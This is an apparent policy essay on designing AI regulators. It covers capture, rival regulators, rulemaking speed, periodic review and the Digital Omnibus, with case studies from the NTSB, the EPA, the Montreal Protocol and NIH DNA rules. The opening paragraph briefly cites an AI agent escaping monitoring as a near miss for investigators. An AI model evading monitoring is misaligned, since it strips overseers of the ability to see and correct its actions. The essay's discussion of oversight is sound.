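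The NTSB is a poor target for capture because it has no licences or exemptions to give away. The same lack of power let the FAA ignore its advice for eight years, until people died. If an AI regulator ignored a similar warning, the resulting disaster might be far worse than a plane crash. An AI investigator would therefore need to examine near misses, such as an agent that briefly escaped monitoring, and publish the regulator's replies. It would also need some protection from politicians. President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice chairman in May 2025.

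The Minerals Management Service had the opposite design. It leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected the government's share of the income and inspected the rigs. Strict inspections could delay the drilling that brought in billions of dollars a year. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in April 2010, the Interior Department divided these jobs among two bureaus and a separate revenue office.

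The new structure removed a conflict of interest but couldn't give the regulator expertise or political support. In early 2011 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) added the department's management of oil and gas to its list of high-risk programmes, partly because the department was struggling to recruit skilled staff while it reorganised. In 2019 the new safety bureau relaxed parts of a well-control rule it had adopted in response to the spill. Separation therefore makes a regulator's mistakes easier to see, but still leaves others to correct them.

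### Rival regulators

When two regulators have authority over the same company, each can expose the other's failures. In 2002 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, published emails in which analysts at Merrill Lynch privately disparaged shares they were recommending to the public. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission, which had been slow to act, then joined the investigation. The next year, ten firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion.

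Rivalry between regulators has a very different effect when companies can choose among them. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency, was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and a bank could often switch to another agency by changing its legal form. Washington Mutual, which paid more than a tenth of the office's fees, collapsed in 2008. Congress abolished the office in the financial reforms that followed.

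*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues, compares state and federal supervisors who took turns examining state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Because both examined the same banks, differences between banks can't explain the gap. A bank free to choose its supervisor would have had good reason to prefer the state.

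This is the main danger in the best-known proposal for competing AI regulators. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggest that governments specify the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. An outdated rule would be unlikely to last because companies could move to a regulator with a better one. The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act are a partial version of this idea.

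Hadfield and Clark expect the government to stop companies from choosing the mildest regulator. It would measure each regulator's results and withdraw the licences of regulators that fall short. That could work for frequent failures, such as chatbots giving bad medical advice, but much less well for catastrophes. Suppose a lax regulator oversees two developers, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The first catastrophe would take about 50 years on average to happen, and until then the lax regulator would look as good as a strict one, and cheaper. For rare dangers, the government would have to repeat the regulators' tests itself.

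State AI laws are more like Spitzer's rivalry with the SEC, because a large developer with customers across the country can't choose Illinois law and ignore California's. Supporters of preemption object to this overlap. Developers generally sell the same model everywhere, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for people who never voted for its legislature. If states adopted conflicting definitions and deadlines, companies would also spend money on paperwork that didn't improve safety. For now, the three frontier laws are nearly identical, so this cost is small.

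The case against preemption is that no other regulator could step in if the single federal one were captured or lost its powers. In 2004 a federal bank regulator exempted national banks from state laws against predatory lending. Lei Ding, Roberto Quercia and colleagues found in 2012 that some types of loan from the exempted banks then became more likely to default in states where those laws were strong. Even the three-year preemption in the June draft could have left a gap if the federal regulator had failed to act. Congress could have both uniform rules and rival enforcers by setting one list of federal duties and letting state attorneys general enforce it too, as some federal consumer laws already do.

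### Has challenge made American rulemaking too slow?

Any right to challenge a regulator can also be used to delay it, and large companies can best afford the lawyers. Patty and colleagues found that business groups dominate lobbying of agencies at least as much as they dominate lobbying of legislatures. The Center for Progressive Reform argues in *The Human Cost of Regulatory Ossification* that industries oppose new rules constantly, while the people the rules would protect apply pressure only occasionally.

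"Ossification" is the theory that courts, Congress and the White House have added so many requirements that agencies take far too long to make rules or stop trying. If it is true, procedure can entrench an old rule even if no group defends it, because replacing the rule means going through the process again.

Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, studied 2,718 Interior Department rules, comparing those made between 1950 and 1975 with those made between 1976 and 1990, after most of the supposed ossification had occurred. The average time from proposal to final rule differed only slightly between the two periods. The department finished most rules within a year and the vast majority within two. Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for ossification was mixed and relatively weak.

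Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, raised three objections. Courts had already slowed rulemaking before 1976, so the earlier period was a poor baseline. The study also measured time only from an agency's published proposal, although most of the work may come before that. The 90 air pollution rules that Wagner, Barnes and Peters examined took an average of four years to reach proposal and another year and a half to finish. At that ratio, a rule that took two years after its proposal would have taken more than seven overall. Finally, Pierce argued that ossification affects only the roughly 100 high-stakes rules issued each year, and that thousands of routine rules hide the problem.

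Pierce's last objection is the strongest. The seven-year estimate is doubtful, because rules on toxic air pollution are probably more contentious than most of what the Interior Department does. But an average over thousands of routine rules is weak evidence of how long the few that powerful companies fight will take. Pierce admits that nobody has systematically measured this for a large sample of contested rules, and that most existing studies cover only one or a few.

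Other tests also find little sign of a general slowdown. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a 1992 study of 150 environmental rules that found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 state agency leaders, whose answers suggest that their agencies issue many rules, and quickly, though the leaders may have flattered their own agencies. Federal agencies publish more than 2,000 final rules a year on average, according to the GAO.

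American rulemaking as a whole has not stalled, but a rule that imposed new duties on frontier developers would probably be contentious enough to be delayed. Delay can also weaken regulation, as it did when President Trump revoked the 2023 AI executive order before the Commerce Department had finished its reporting rule.

### Should AI regulators be exempt?

Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that an agency licensing AI models couldn't keep up with the technology under ordinary procedure. White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment commonly takes another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule can take 90 more. Together, these steps can take eight months, not counting the time the agency needs to write the rule and answer the comments. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight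 months. To put the same questions to ten or more companies, the agency also needs a separate approval, which can take more than 200 days.

White House reviews are usually quicker than the limit. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB* puts the typical length at about two and a half months. But a regulator that followed every step could still be working on last year's models. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from public comment, White House review and the paperwork law, though they don't propose unlimited discretion. They expect the Constitution to require clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to go to court if the courts treat a licence to release a model as a restriction on speech.

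Export controls show what can happen without ordinary procedure. Congress has exempted them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on public comment and court review. The exemption helped the Commerce Department act against Anthropic's models within three days of their release, and let it allow H20 sales to China to resume alongside a revenue-sharing deal without asking the public for comment. Such freedom most benefits people who can call a senior official. Start-ups and university researchers depend much more on published rules and a chance to object. Secrecy increases the insiders' advantage, as with the unpublished federal framework for reviewing models before release.

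Agencies already have a faster method that keeps some of these protections. If they have a good reason to skip the proposal, they can issue an "interim final rule", which can take effect immediately, and collect comments afterwards. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* reviewed 116 such major rules from January 2013 to January 2025, along with 12 that used a related shortcut. Agencies invited comments on 99% of the interim rules. An earlier GAO review found that they did so for only 63% of major rules issued without a proposal.

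Taking comments after a rule takes effect is a better model for urgent AI rules than a complete exemption, although late comments may have less influence because companies have started to comply and officials have committed themselves. Congress could let the regulator change a technical definition immediately, provided it published its reasons, answered comments within six months and remained open to challenge in court. Congress could also exempt the regulator from the paperwork law, which would save months without preventing anyone from objecting.

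### What the AI laws and bills provide

Present AI laws and bills contain parts of these arrangements, but none of them pays an outside group to argue against the regulator.

| | State frontier laws | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public challenge | Anyone may report an incident, but New York and Illinois create no private right to sue | Public sees summaries and redacted assessments | Companies that build on a model can file complaints about its developer |
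| Outside experts with access | Paid auditor in Illinois, chosen by the developer | Licensed verifier, chosen by the developer | Independent scientific panel can send the AI Office alerts about risks |
| Separation of functions | In California, one office receives incident reports and the attorney general enforces the law | Testing institute has no licensing role, and the GAO reports on verifiers | AI Office both evaluates models and enforces the rules |
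| Rival regulators | Three states with similar laws | State attorneys general can request reports | Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models |

The European panel comes closest to Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal, because its experts can warn of risks the regulator has missed. But the Commission selects them, and they advise the AI Office rather than oppose it. Britain's AI Security Institute, like the NTSB, investigates without regulating, but it lacks the NTSB's subpoena power and can't force companies to hand over evidence.

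A funded advocate would be the cheapest of the missing pieces. New York and Illinois already charge large developers for the running costs of their schemes. If six developers split the cost of an office with a $2 million annual budget, each would pay about $333,000 a year. The office could read the confidential incident reports and audits, argue for stricter rules when the regulator had become too lenient, and argue for repeal when a rule no longer did any good. The legislature would have to make arguing for repeal an explicit duty, because an office that could only ask for more regulation would be one more group defending old rules.

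## Periodic review and planned adaptation

A funded advocate could argue that an AI rule no longer did any good, but nobody would have to reopen the rule. Periodic review forces someone to reopen it on a schedule. Unlike a sunset clause, it leaves the rule in force if nobody acts. This prevents a deadlocked legislature from ending a useful protection by accident, but it also makes it easy for an obsolete rule to stay in place.

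Without scheduled reviews, regulators can leave a decision alone for decades, whether it was too lenient or too strict. The FDA accepted trans fats as safe in 1976. A large study linked them to heart disease in 1993, but the agency didn't require labels until 2003 or move to ban them until 2013. In *Lessons of the Past*, the MIT political scientist Kenneth Oye (2016) estimates that the delay caused 7,000 to 30,000 extra deaths a year. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report, describes a requirement that is now too strict. Regulators required extra metal in cast parts when engineers understood casting poorly, and the requirement remains even though engineers now understand it well.

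### What a review needs in order to work

A review is likely to keep a rule up to date only if it has

- a trigger, such as a date or an accident, that the rule's author can't cancel,
- fresh evidence that someone is paid to produce,
- a reviewer who is independent of the rule's author, and
- power to amend the rule without a new statute.

Planned adaptation commits a regulator to revisiting a rule and funds research to gather new evidence. According to IRGC, the research is often the weaker part of existing systems.

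People have less reason to gather evidence if nobody can easily act on it. Suppose a $5 million study has a 30% chance of finding a mistake, and correcting the mistake would be worth $50 million. If the regulator would correct it nine times out of ten, the study's expected benefit is $13.5 million. If the correction needs a new statute, which would pass one time in five, the expected benefit is only $3 million, less than the study costs.

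The power to amend also lets a hostile official weaken a rule that still works. The main safeguards are an independent reviewer and a duty to justify changes with evidence.

### How rare planned adaptation is

Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all told federal agencies to review their old rules. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for signs that such reviews had happened. They collected 32 federal initiatives, most of them on health, safety or the environment, and dropped more than half because they couldn't confirm that agencies had carried them out or had changed anything of substance. Six of those dropped were promises to review rules every two, three or five years.

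Other agencies either gathered evidence on their rules or changed them, but did not do both. The Department of Transportation shelved about 70 rules without first gathering evidence on what they had achieved. The department's car safety agency published studies of how well its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which a study had led to a change in a rule.

Only five programmes both gathered new evidence and used it to reconsider policy. They were the reviews of air quality standards, the National Transportation Safety Board's investigations of air crashes, the monitoring of medicines after approval, and the separate nutrition guidelines for people and animals. All five kept the people who assessed the evidence apart from those who decided what to do about it. Four drew on the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government. The push to adapt generally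 came from outside the agency, often from Congress.

McCray and colleagues suggest several reasons agencies and interest groups resist. Officials don't want to look indecisive, and they have little money for re-examining old decisions. Companies may prefer a poor but stable rule to a better one that keeps changing. Public interest groups may fear losing a second fight against richer opponents.

The survey is good evidence that planned adaptation is rare in the United States, but it can't show that adaptive programmes produce better rules, because the programmes were selected for their design rather than their results. The classification also involves judgment. Oye's later presentation of the survey counts four successes; it includes a review of radiation standards but leaves out aviation and medicines.

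### Fifty years of air quality reviews

In 1970 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits on common air pollutants. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards* (2002) explains that amendments in 1977 added a review every five years and a committee of outside scientists. EPA staff summarise the research on a pollutant, and the committee checks the summary. The head of the EPA then proposes a limit, takes public comments and makes the final decision. He or she must explain any important departure from the committee's advice. The statute requires the limits to protect public health with a margin of safety, and the agency decides what they should be.

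The EPA has changed what it measures, as well as how much it allows, in response to evidence. The first limit on soot and other particulates, in 1971, covered particles of nearly all sizes. Later research found that the smallest ones do the most harm. The Harvard Six Cities study followed more than 8,000 people and reported in 1993 that death rates were 26% higher in the dirtiest city than in the cleanest, after adjusting for smoking and other risks. In 1997 the EPA set its first limit on fine particles. Congress also funded a ten-year research programme to inform upcoming reviews. The EPA can also relax limits, as it did in 1979 for ozone, the main ingredient of smog.

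The EPA has rarely kept to the schedule. Its *Review of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2020) lists earlier particulate reviews completed in 1987, 1997, 2006 and 2012. The 2020 review was the fifth, but the law had required nine by the end of that year.

Outsiders can sue the EPA over a missed deadline. Yeatman (2014) explains that reformers saw deadlines and such lawsuits as a remedy for agency capture. This approach has often worked. The 1997 limit followed a suit by the American Lung Association, and the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality* attributes a later tightening, published in January 2013, partly to a court order and a consent agreement.

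The latest dispute began in December 2020, when the first Trump administration kept the annual limit for fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. The scientific committee had failed to agree on whether to lower it. The Biden administration dismissed the committee's members in 2021, appointed new ones and updated the scientific assessment. The new committee agreed unanimously that 12 was too high, and most members recommended between 8 and 10. The EPA chose 9 in 2024. New studies had appeared since the earlier review, but outsiders can't easily tell how much the committee's shift was due to the new studies and how much to its new members.

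The second Trump administration at first planned to write a new rule to replace the EPA's 2024 soot standard, and would have had to justify a weaker limit. In November 2025 it instead asked the D.C. Circuit to strike the standard down. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, describes the request as part of a wider effort to avoid full rulemaking. The court refused in June 2026 and upheld the limit in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). Another court then ordered the agency to identify the areas that violate the new limit by February 6, 2027, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026). Industry groups have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, Chemnick (2026) reports in *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*.

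The appeals court also held that the EPA may revise a limit early without a full review of the science. This lets the agency respond quickly to new research, but the law firm Bracewell (2026) points out that the current EPA could use the same freedom to reopen the 2024 limit.

The reviews of the other five pollutants are overdue. Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026) reported in April that the EPA last finished a carbon monoxide review in 2011. Environmental groups would normally sue, but they have held back because they expect this administration to use a review to weaken the limits. A deadline enforced by lawsuits therefore works only while someone who can afford to sue expects to gain from the review.

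### How the Montreal Protocol tightened its own limits

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. It originally required industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the late 1990s. It also required members to reassess the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, after consulting panels of experts. The panels now cover the state of the ozone layer, the effects of losing it, and the cost and availability of substitutes.

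Members don't need to negotiate a new treaty to tighten the timetable for a chemical that the current one already covers. If they can't agree unanimously, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The adjustment then binds every member, usually after six months. Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

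The members used this power almost immediately. By 1990 the evidence that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole was much stronger, and they agreed to phase out the main ones by 2000. In 1992 they moved the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 and received financial help. Countries have now eliminated about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the treaty controls. In 2022 the scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

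The design helped, but so did the industry's incentives. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it expected to sell the substitutes. Farmers who used the pesticide methyl bromide had more to lose. Industrial countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, but members allowed exemptions for critical uses, and California strawberry growers kept theirs until 2016. Members' regular reviews reduced the amounts allowed but took more than a decade to end this narrow group's privilege.

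Independent measurement also made cheating harder. In 2018 scientists monitoring the atmosphere reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted. AI regulators have no equivalent of air samples, which anyone can collect without a company's permission.

### The committee that relaxed its own controls

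In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice together DNA from different species. Some feared creating a dangerous microbe, and in 1974 a group of leading researchers called for a pause in certain experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that October. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that banned some experiments and assigned others to one of four levels of laboratory containment.

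The NIH then paid for experiments to test whether the danger was real. In one, researchers put DNA from a mouse virus into laboratory bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria. They reported in 1979 that the mice rarely became infected, and that the virus itself was far more dangerous than the bacteria carrying its DNA. Specialists who met in 1977 had already concluded that the weakened bacteria used in most laboratories were very unlikely to cause an epidemic.

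The NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and several more times over the next few years, until most routine experiments needed no special approval. Congress considered several bills on the subject in 1977 but passed none. If it had written the 1976 containment levels into a statute, relaxing them would have required another statute.

Critics reasonably complained at the time that biologists were judging the safety of their own field. The committee initially had few members from outside science, and the government added more in 1978. But no known epidemic has come from the experiments the NIH released from control, so relaxing the rules looks like adaptation rather than eroding safety.

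Winding down the committee took much longer. During the 1980s it began reviewing proposals for trials of gene therapy, which changes a patient's genes to treat a disease. The FDA also reviewed these trials. In 1996 the NIH's director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the committee, but many people objected that it was the only place where experts debated the trials in public. The NIH kept the committee but the next year took away its power to approve trials. In 2019 the agency ended the committee's gene therapy reviews, which it considered unnecessary duplication, and gave the committee a new name and a broader advisory role.

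The committee created little economic rent for anyone, which made its controls easier to relax. Its evidence also stayed relevant because researchers kept using the same strains of bacteria. A reassuring test of one AI model is much weaker evidence that the next model is safe, so AI regulators would have to keep paying for new tests.

### Review duties in AI law

| | Trigger | Source of evidence | Reviewer | Change without a new statute? |
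|---|---|---|---|---|
| US air standards | Every five years | Public research | Outside scientists | Yes, by the EPA |
| Montreal Protocol | Every four years or less | Research and air monitoring | Expert panels | Yes, for chemicals already covered |
| Recombinant DNA | New evidence | NIH-funded tests | Advisory committee | Yes, by the NIH |
| California SB 53 | Every year from 2027 | Existing evidence and outside advice | Department of Technology | No |
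| Federal draft, June 2026 | Every year from 2028 | Federal testing institute | The same institute | Partly, by the Commerce Department |
| EU compute threshold | No fixed date | AI Office and scientific panel | European Commission | Yes, by the Commission |

California requires a yearly review by the Department of Technology, which is fairly independent because it neither wrote the law nor enforces it. But the department can only make recommendations, and it has to review only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It doesn't have to consider whether the law's requirements for developers work, so its reviews could miss that the safety frameworks developers must publish had become useless.

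The Future of Privacy Forum reports that under the federal draft, the director of the testing institute would recommend changes to key definitions every year starting in January 2028. The Commerce Secretary could write rules to carry out the law, including rules on which changes to a model are large enough to count. If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, its three-year limit would have left time for only two rounds of recommendations.

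The European Union has the strongest power to amend. Its Commission can change the compute threshold unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, a period they can extend to six. That power runs until August 2029 and renews automatically for another five years unless either opposes the renewal. But the Commission has no deadline for using it. The AI Act's general review is due by August 2029 and every four years after that. Developers keep needing less computation to reach the same capability, so the threshold could become far too high between reviews.

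The Commission could fix this without new legislation by promising to publish a decision on the threshold every year, with advice from the Act's independent scientific panel. California's legislature could give its department a similar power to change the threshold within statutory limits.

### Was the Digital Omnibus adaptation or erosion?

The EU has already made one large change to the AI Act, through a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The Act's "high-risk" duties require companies to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight when AI is used in areas such as hiring, lending and policing. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the amendment took effect six days earlier and postponed them to December 2, 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI built into products such as toys and lifts by a year, to August 2, 2028.

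Supporters had a practical reason for the delay. European standards bodies were late in producing the technical standards companies needed to comply, and several governments hadn't appointed authorities to enforce the rules. Enforcing the rules on time could have meant punishing companies for failing to meet requirements that nobody had fully explained. The amendment also tightened the law by banning apps that create fake nude images of real people.

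Opponents had good reasons to be suspicious. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The Commission proposed the amendment that November without a full impact assessment. Nobody had shown that hiring or lending software had become less risky, and people would go without the new protections for another 16 months.

A change can be justified even if companies asked for it, so comparing the change with the reason for it is more useful than looking at who supported it. Late standards justify delaying a duty, but not repealing or weakening it. The Commission first proposed tying the start of the duties to the readiness of the standards, with a final deadline. The adopted law fixed the dates instead, so late standards can't delay the duties again unless legislators pass another amendment.

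The postponement therefore looks more like adaptation to inadequate preparation than lasting erosion, although it suspended protections when the reasons for them still applied. The EPA's attempt to remove its soot limit was much closer to erosion, because the agency wanted to avoid the process that would have required it to justify a weaker limit. The Omnibus will be easier to judge in late 2027. If the standards are ready by then and legislators postpone the duties again, the original reason will no longer explain the delay.

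### When reviewers defend their own rules

Officials who wrote a rule have their reputations invested in it. Oye describes how the US Department of Agriculture tested for mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease that people can catch from infected beef. In 2004 the department's scientists recommended extra tests on a suspicious sample. Senior officials refused, partly because they believed these would undermine confidence in the department's procedures. The department's inspector general had the sample retested in 2005, and it was positive.

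A scheduled review can fail in the same way. In 2012 the Obama administration set fuel-economy and emissions limits for cars up to 2025 and promised a review halfway through. IRGC noted in 2016 that oil prices had since fallen far below what officials had expected, which weakened the original case for the limits. The EPA had until April 2018 to finish its part of the review, but it finished in January 2017, a week before President Obama left office, and kept its limits. The Trump administration reopened the decision and loosened the limits in 2020. Each administration could use the review to protect its own policy.

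Separating reviewers from the rule's author helps, but governments can undo the separation. The second Trump administration dismissed the EPA's scientific committee in January 2025, four years after the Biden administration had done the same. The human nutrition reviews have better protection because the National Academies choose the experts, and the agencies that fund the reviews have no power to approve drafts. They can still withdraw their funding, however. McCray and colleagues found that these reviews happened about every five years until the programme lost its core funding in the 1990s and had to find sponsors for each one.

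For AI, a legislature could let an outside scientific body choose the reviewers, and pay them from the fees that large developers already owe in New York and Illinois. The federal draft did neither. It gave the review to a testing institute that could also have charged developers fees, so the institute could have increased its own income by recommending that more companies be covered.

### Reviewing rules one at a time

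Rules that look sensible individually may work badly together. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, adapt the programming term "technical debt," which refers to shortcuts that make later work on a program harder. "Regulatory debt" builds up when a government handles a new technology with laws written for other purposes. Their examples include using export controls to withdraw Anthropic's models in June. They want Congress to rebuild technology regulation and create an expert agency covering competition and data protection as well as AI safety.

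Ramzanali and Lenhart also criticise a proposal by Demis Hassabis to oversee AI through an industry body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and a government agency supervises it. An AI version would have neither the laws nor the supervision unless Congress provided them. Reviewers who looked only at the AI body's own rules could find them well written and still miss that problem.

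Separate reviews can also miss duplication. Illinois will require audits from 2028, California will soon designate private organisations to verify AI risks, and Congress is considering licensed verifiers. Reviewers might find each scheme useful without asking whether a developer needs all of them.

Rebuilding AI law from scratch would put every existing protection up for negotiation at once, and the largest companies could best afford to take part. It would also take years, and the present rules might lapse or weaken in the meantime. The body of AI law is still small enough for legislators to revise piece by piece.

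Congress could review many old rules at once by using a method it has tested on military bases. Closing a surplus base saves a little money for everyone but eliminates jobs in one district, so members used to block individual closures. From 1988 Congress let an independent commission draw up a single list of closures, which took effect unless Congress rejected all of it. Five rounds of this closed more than 350 sites. In 2013, Michael Mandel and Diana Carew of the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, proposed a similar commission for old regulations. A group that profits from one obsolete rule would have to defeat the whole package to save it. But a commission with a hostile majority could use the package to remove rules that still work, so it should have to publish evidence against each rule on its list.

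By 2029, California, New York and Illinois will all be producing yearly reports that can recommend changes to their frontier AI laws. As a smaller first step, the three states could conduct one joint review and change their shared definitions on the same day. They could then correct an outdated number without giving up the uniformity that companies value.
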